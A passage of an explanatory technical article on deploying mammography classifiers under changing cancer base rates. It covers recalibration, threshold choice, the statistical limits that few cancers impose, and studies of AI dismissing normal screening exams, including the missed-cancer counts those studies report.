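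The assumption also fails when the mix of cancers in the clinic differs from the mix in training. Suppose a faint mark appears in 5% of healthy women and in 10% of the training cancers, which are mostly large. The network learns a likelihood ratio of 2. If the clinic's cancers are smaller and 30% of them show the mark, the true ratio is 6. After correction to a base rate of 0.6%, the network estimates a 1.2% risk for a woman with the mark, but her real risk is 3.5%.

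*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method for new scanners that makes the opposite assumption, that the base rate is roughly the same and the scores change because the images do. In a clinic with more disease, it would lower some of the extra high scores as if the scanner had caused them. The paper therefore advises against using it automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown.

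### Estimating the clinic's base rate

A hospital can take its base rate from its own records or from published statistics. It can also estimate the rate from unlabelled images, using the classifier's known error rates:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If sensitivity is 90%, the false alarm rate is 5% and the classifier flags 5.5% of women, the estimated cancer rate is (5.5% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 0.6%. This method works poorly when disease is rare, because nearly all the flagged women are healthy. With 10,000 women, chance alone could put the estimate between 0.1% and 1.1%. If a new scanner raised the false alarm rate to 6% and the calculation still used 5%, the estimate would triple to 1.8% even though the number of cancers hadn't changed.

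*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) concludes from 30 medical tasks that base rates can be estimated accurately from data. For breast screening, the published detection rates are probably safer than an estimate. They don't have to be exact, since using 0.9% instead of 0.6% raises the corrected probability in the worked example only from 0.18 to 0.25.

### Base-rate shifts across 30 medical tasks

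An earlier study by the same research group, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail on what happens without a correction. The group trained networks for 30 tasks, on images that included X-rays, brain scans, retinal photographs and views from inside the gut. They tested each network on sets in which the most common class was 1 to 10 times as common as the rarest.

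Calibration got worse as the class mix moved away from that of the balanced development set. Temperature scaling, which has no intercept, did not prevent this. Recalibrating with an intercept and the new base rates kept calibration error close to zero, even with base rates deliberately set slightly wrong.

Thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. In an invented example, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 40, and a clinic can choose a low threshold (95% sensitivity, 15% false alarms) or a high one (85% and 4%). If 20% of 1,000 women have cancer, the low threshold causes 520 units of harm and the high one 1,232. If only 0.6% have cancer, the high threshold becomes the better choice, causing 76 units of harm compared with 161. In the real tasks, recalibrating and then choosing the most likely class reduced the average harm from errors by 25%, with all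 errors counted as equally bad.

Reported accuracy differed by up to 0.41 between the development and deployment sets, and the F-score by up to 0.46, while AUROC stayed stable. A program that always gave the more common of two labels would produce the same difference in accuracy, since it would score 0.50 on a balanced set and 0.91 on a set where that label was 10 times as common as the other.

Godau and colleagues propose a workflow with five steps:

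1. Estimate the base rates where the classifier will be used, and check that the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the reverse.
2. Recalibrate on held-out images, weighting each class by its new share divided by its old one. For a move from 20% to 0.6%, cancers get a weight of 0.006/0.2 = 0.03 and normal images 0.994/0.8 = 1.24. This adjusts the offset and also corrects scores that were too extreme to begin with.
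3. Measure performance by expected cost at the new base rate π, which for two classes is π × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.
4. Choose the label with the lowest expected cost for each image.
5. Test the result on real data from the new place.

The last step matters more than it appears to in the experiments. The team created its shifts by drawing different numbers of images from the same collections, so the appearance of each class didn't change. A ratio of 10 to 1 is also much lower than the 166 to 1 at a clinic with a 0.6% cancer rate. Few researchers do even the early steps. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, one mentioned recalibration, and about three-quarters didn't report how they turned scores into decisions.

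### How few cancers limit any threshold

A clinic can check its recall rate within weeks, but checking sensitivity takes much longer because only the cancers contribute to the estimate. If a test set has n cancers and the true sensitivity is s, the standard error of the estimate is √(s(1 − s)/n), however many healthy women the set includes.

| Cancers in test set | Cancers found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval | Screens needed at 0.6% |
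|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 22 | 92% | 73% to 99% | 4,000 |
| 500 | 458 | 92% | 89% to 94% | 83,000 |

With 24 cancers, the result could come from a classifier that misses a quarter of all cancers or from one that misses 1%. One of the two services in the health service study had only 23 cancers after about two months. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 exams by their calculation. At the detection rate in their data, 8 per 1,000, it would take 19,000 to 25,000 exams.

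Choosing the threshold on the same few cancers also makes it more likely to miss new ones. If a team sets the threshold just below the lowest score among 24 cancers, it catches all 24. But the next cancer is as likely as any of them to have the lowest score of the 25, so it has a 4% chance of falling below the threshold. With 500 cancers, the chance is 0.2%.

To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 98% of cancers at a fixed threshold, a classifier has to detect 149 new cancers without missing any. At a 0.6% base rate, collecting that many cancers takes about 25,000 screens. Adding cancers to the test set is a sensible shortcut because sensitivity doesn't depend on the base rate, but the added cancers have to resemble those the clinic will see.

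### Dismissing normal mammograms unread

Since more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, a program that could safely dismiss some of them would save radiologists a lot of reading. Shafie and colleagues trained a network to do this on the NLBS and RSNA datasets.

An exam's score is the highest score of any of its images, so the program dismisses an exam only if every image scores low. Before each pass through the training data, the program calculates a provisional threshold τ. This is the highest value at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of the dismissed images show cancer. The loss then adds a penalty for each cancer image with a score p that is not at least 0.10 above the threshold:

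penalty = max(0, τ + 0.10 − p)

After training, the team set the final threshold using a fifth of the exams, choosing the highest one that kept sensitivity at 98% or more, then applied it unchanged to the other four-fifths. They repeated this with a sensitivity target of 95%.

At the 98% target, the program dismissed 19.7% of the NLBS exams and 14.3% of the RSNA exams. The guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, cancers make up at most 0.70% of the dismissed exams in NLBS and 1.06% in RSNA. These limits imply that the program dismissed 1 of 119 cancers in NLBS and 6 of 389 in RSNA.

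A limit of 0.70% is less strict than it sounds, because it is higher than the cancer detection rate among all women screened in Germany. The limits are high partly because the collections contain extra cancers. If the RSNA error rates held at a base rate of 0.6%, the program would dismiss about 14,800 of 100,000 exams. Those would include 9 of the 600 cancers, or about one cancer per 1,600 dismissed exams.

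The guarantee doesn't cover sensitivity, and with 1 miss in 119, the true sensitivity in NLBS could be as low as 95%. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to the single network a clinic would install, because the team pooled scores from five networks that each scored a fifth of the exams.

Shafie and colleagues trained the network with five versions of the loss to find out which part of it helped. The table gives the results for the 98% target.

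| Training loss | NLBS exams dismissed | RSNA exams dismissed | NLBS AUROC | RSNA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | target missed | 7.0% | 0.716 | 0.722 |
| Cross-entropy and Brier score | 12.1% | 9.0% | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| Cross-entropy and focal loss | 10.9% | 7.5% | 0.715 | 0.727 |
| The same with a penalty at a fixed threshold | 15.5% | 9.9% | 0.716 | 0.728 |
| The same with a penalty at an updated threshold | 19.7% | 14.3% | 0.722 | 0.714 |

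Adding focal loss or the Brier score made little consistent difference. On RSNA, focal loss barely increased dismissals at the 98% target but raised them from 13.5% to 17.8% at the 95% target. The Brier score increased dismissals slightly at 98% but did not increase them at 95%. Neither changed AUROC by more than 0.005. The Brier score may have improved the predicted probabilities, but the team didn't measure calibration. Better calibration alone would not have increased dismissals, because each network had its own tuned threshold.

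The updated penalty gave the most dismissals on both collections and at both targets. On RSNA it also had the lowest AUROC, so it may improve the ranking among low-scoring exams but worsen it among the rest. The NLBS comparison depends on very few cancers. The one-fifth of exams used to set the threshold contained only 30, and missing even one would have put sensitivity below 98%, so the lowest-scoring cancer determined each threshold. Such a threshold has a 55% chance of missing more than 2% of future cancers. Plain cross-entropy has no NLBS result because it missed at least 3 of the 119 test cancers, while the other four versions missed one each.

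Shafie and colleagues also trained a network on RSNA and used it on NLBS, where it dismissed 13.0% of exams at the 98% target. They first reset the threshold using NLBS exams, so the result tests whether the network's ranking of exams carries over to another population, but not whether a threshold does.

### Missed cancers at larger scale

Two much larger studies show how many cancers a program would dismiss if it dismissed a larger share of exams. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) applied Mirai, a public model that predicts cancer risk, to 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre. In the German study, the commercial system Vara tagged exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. The table counts only cancers that radiologists found.

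| System and threshold | Exams dismissed or tagged normal | Detected cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 0.02 | 9.9% | 2 of 716 (0.3%) |
| Mirai, 0.05 | 36.0% | 30 of 716 (4.2%) |
| Mirai, 0.20 | 74.6% | 141 of 716 (19.7%) |
| Vara, set to tag about 60% | 56.7% | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) |

The threshold of 0.20, which Bernstein and colleagues call mathematically optimal, maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. At this cancer rate, maximizing this sum treats a missed cancer as 131 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. The threshold would save about 600 readings for each cancer missed. Shafie and colleagues quote an Ontario fee of roughly 31 Canadian dollars per reading, so the saving would be less than 19,000 dollars per missed cancer.

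Bernstein and colleagues also estimate that a threshold of 0.05 would cause no additional missed cancers overall. This assumes that radiologists with fewer exams to read would find 30% of the cancers they now miss in the exams they still read. The team chose 30% as an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual figure. Without that improvement, 30 more cancers would be missed.

Vara's threshold held up better than Google's had. The company set it on earlier exams representative of German screening, and the share tagged normal in use was close to the intended 60%. The count of 45 cancers is probably too low, though, because it excludes any that the radiologists also missed. Radiologists who could see the tags found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 exams tagged normal, while those reading without the system found 2.3. Seeing the tag may have led radiologists to look less carefully, but they also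 chose which exams to read with the system, so the groups are not strictly comparable.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the exams the AI tagged normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, almost the same as the 17.6% increase they observed. The gain came from a separate feature that warns radiologists when they are about to mark a suspicious exam as normal. This feature led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while leaving the tagged exams unread would have missed 20 cancers.

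Software updates can also change which exams a threshold selects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores exams from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, so a rule based on that score would treat some women differently after the update.

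MASAI used the older version. Two radiologists read each exam that scored 10 and one read each of the others, which reduced the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers were 12% less common than with standard reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial supports replacing two readers with one for low-scoring exams, but it did not test leaving those exams unread.
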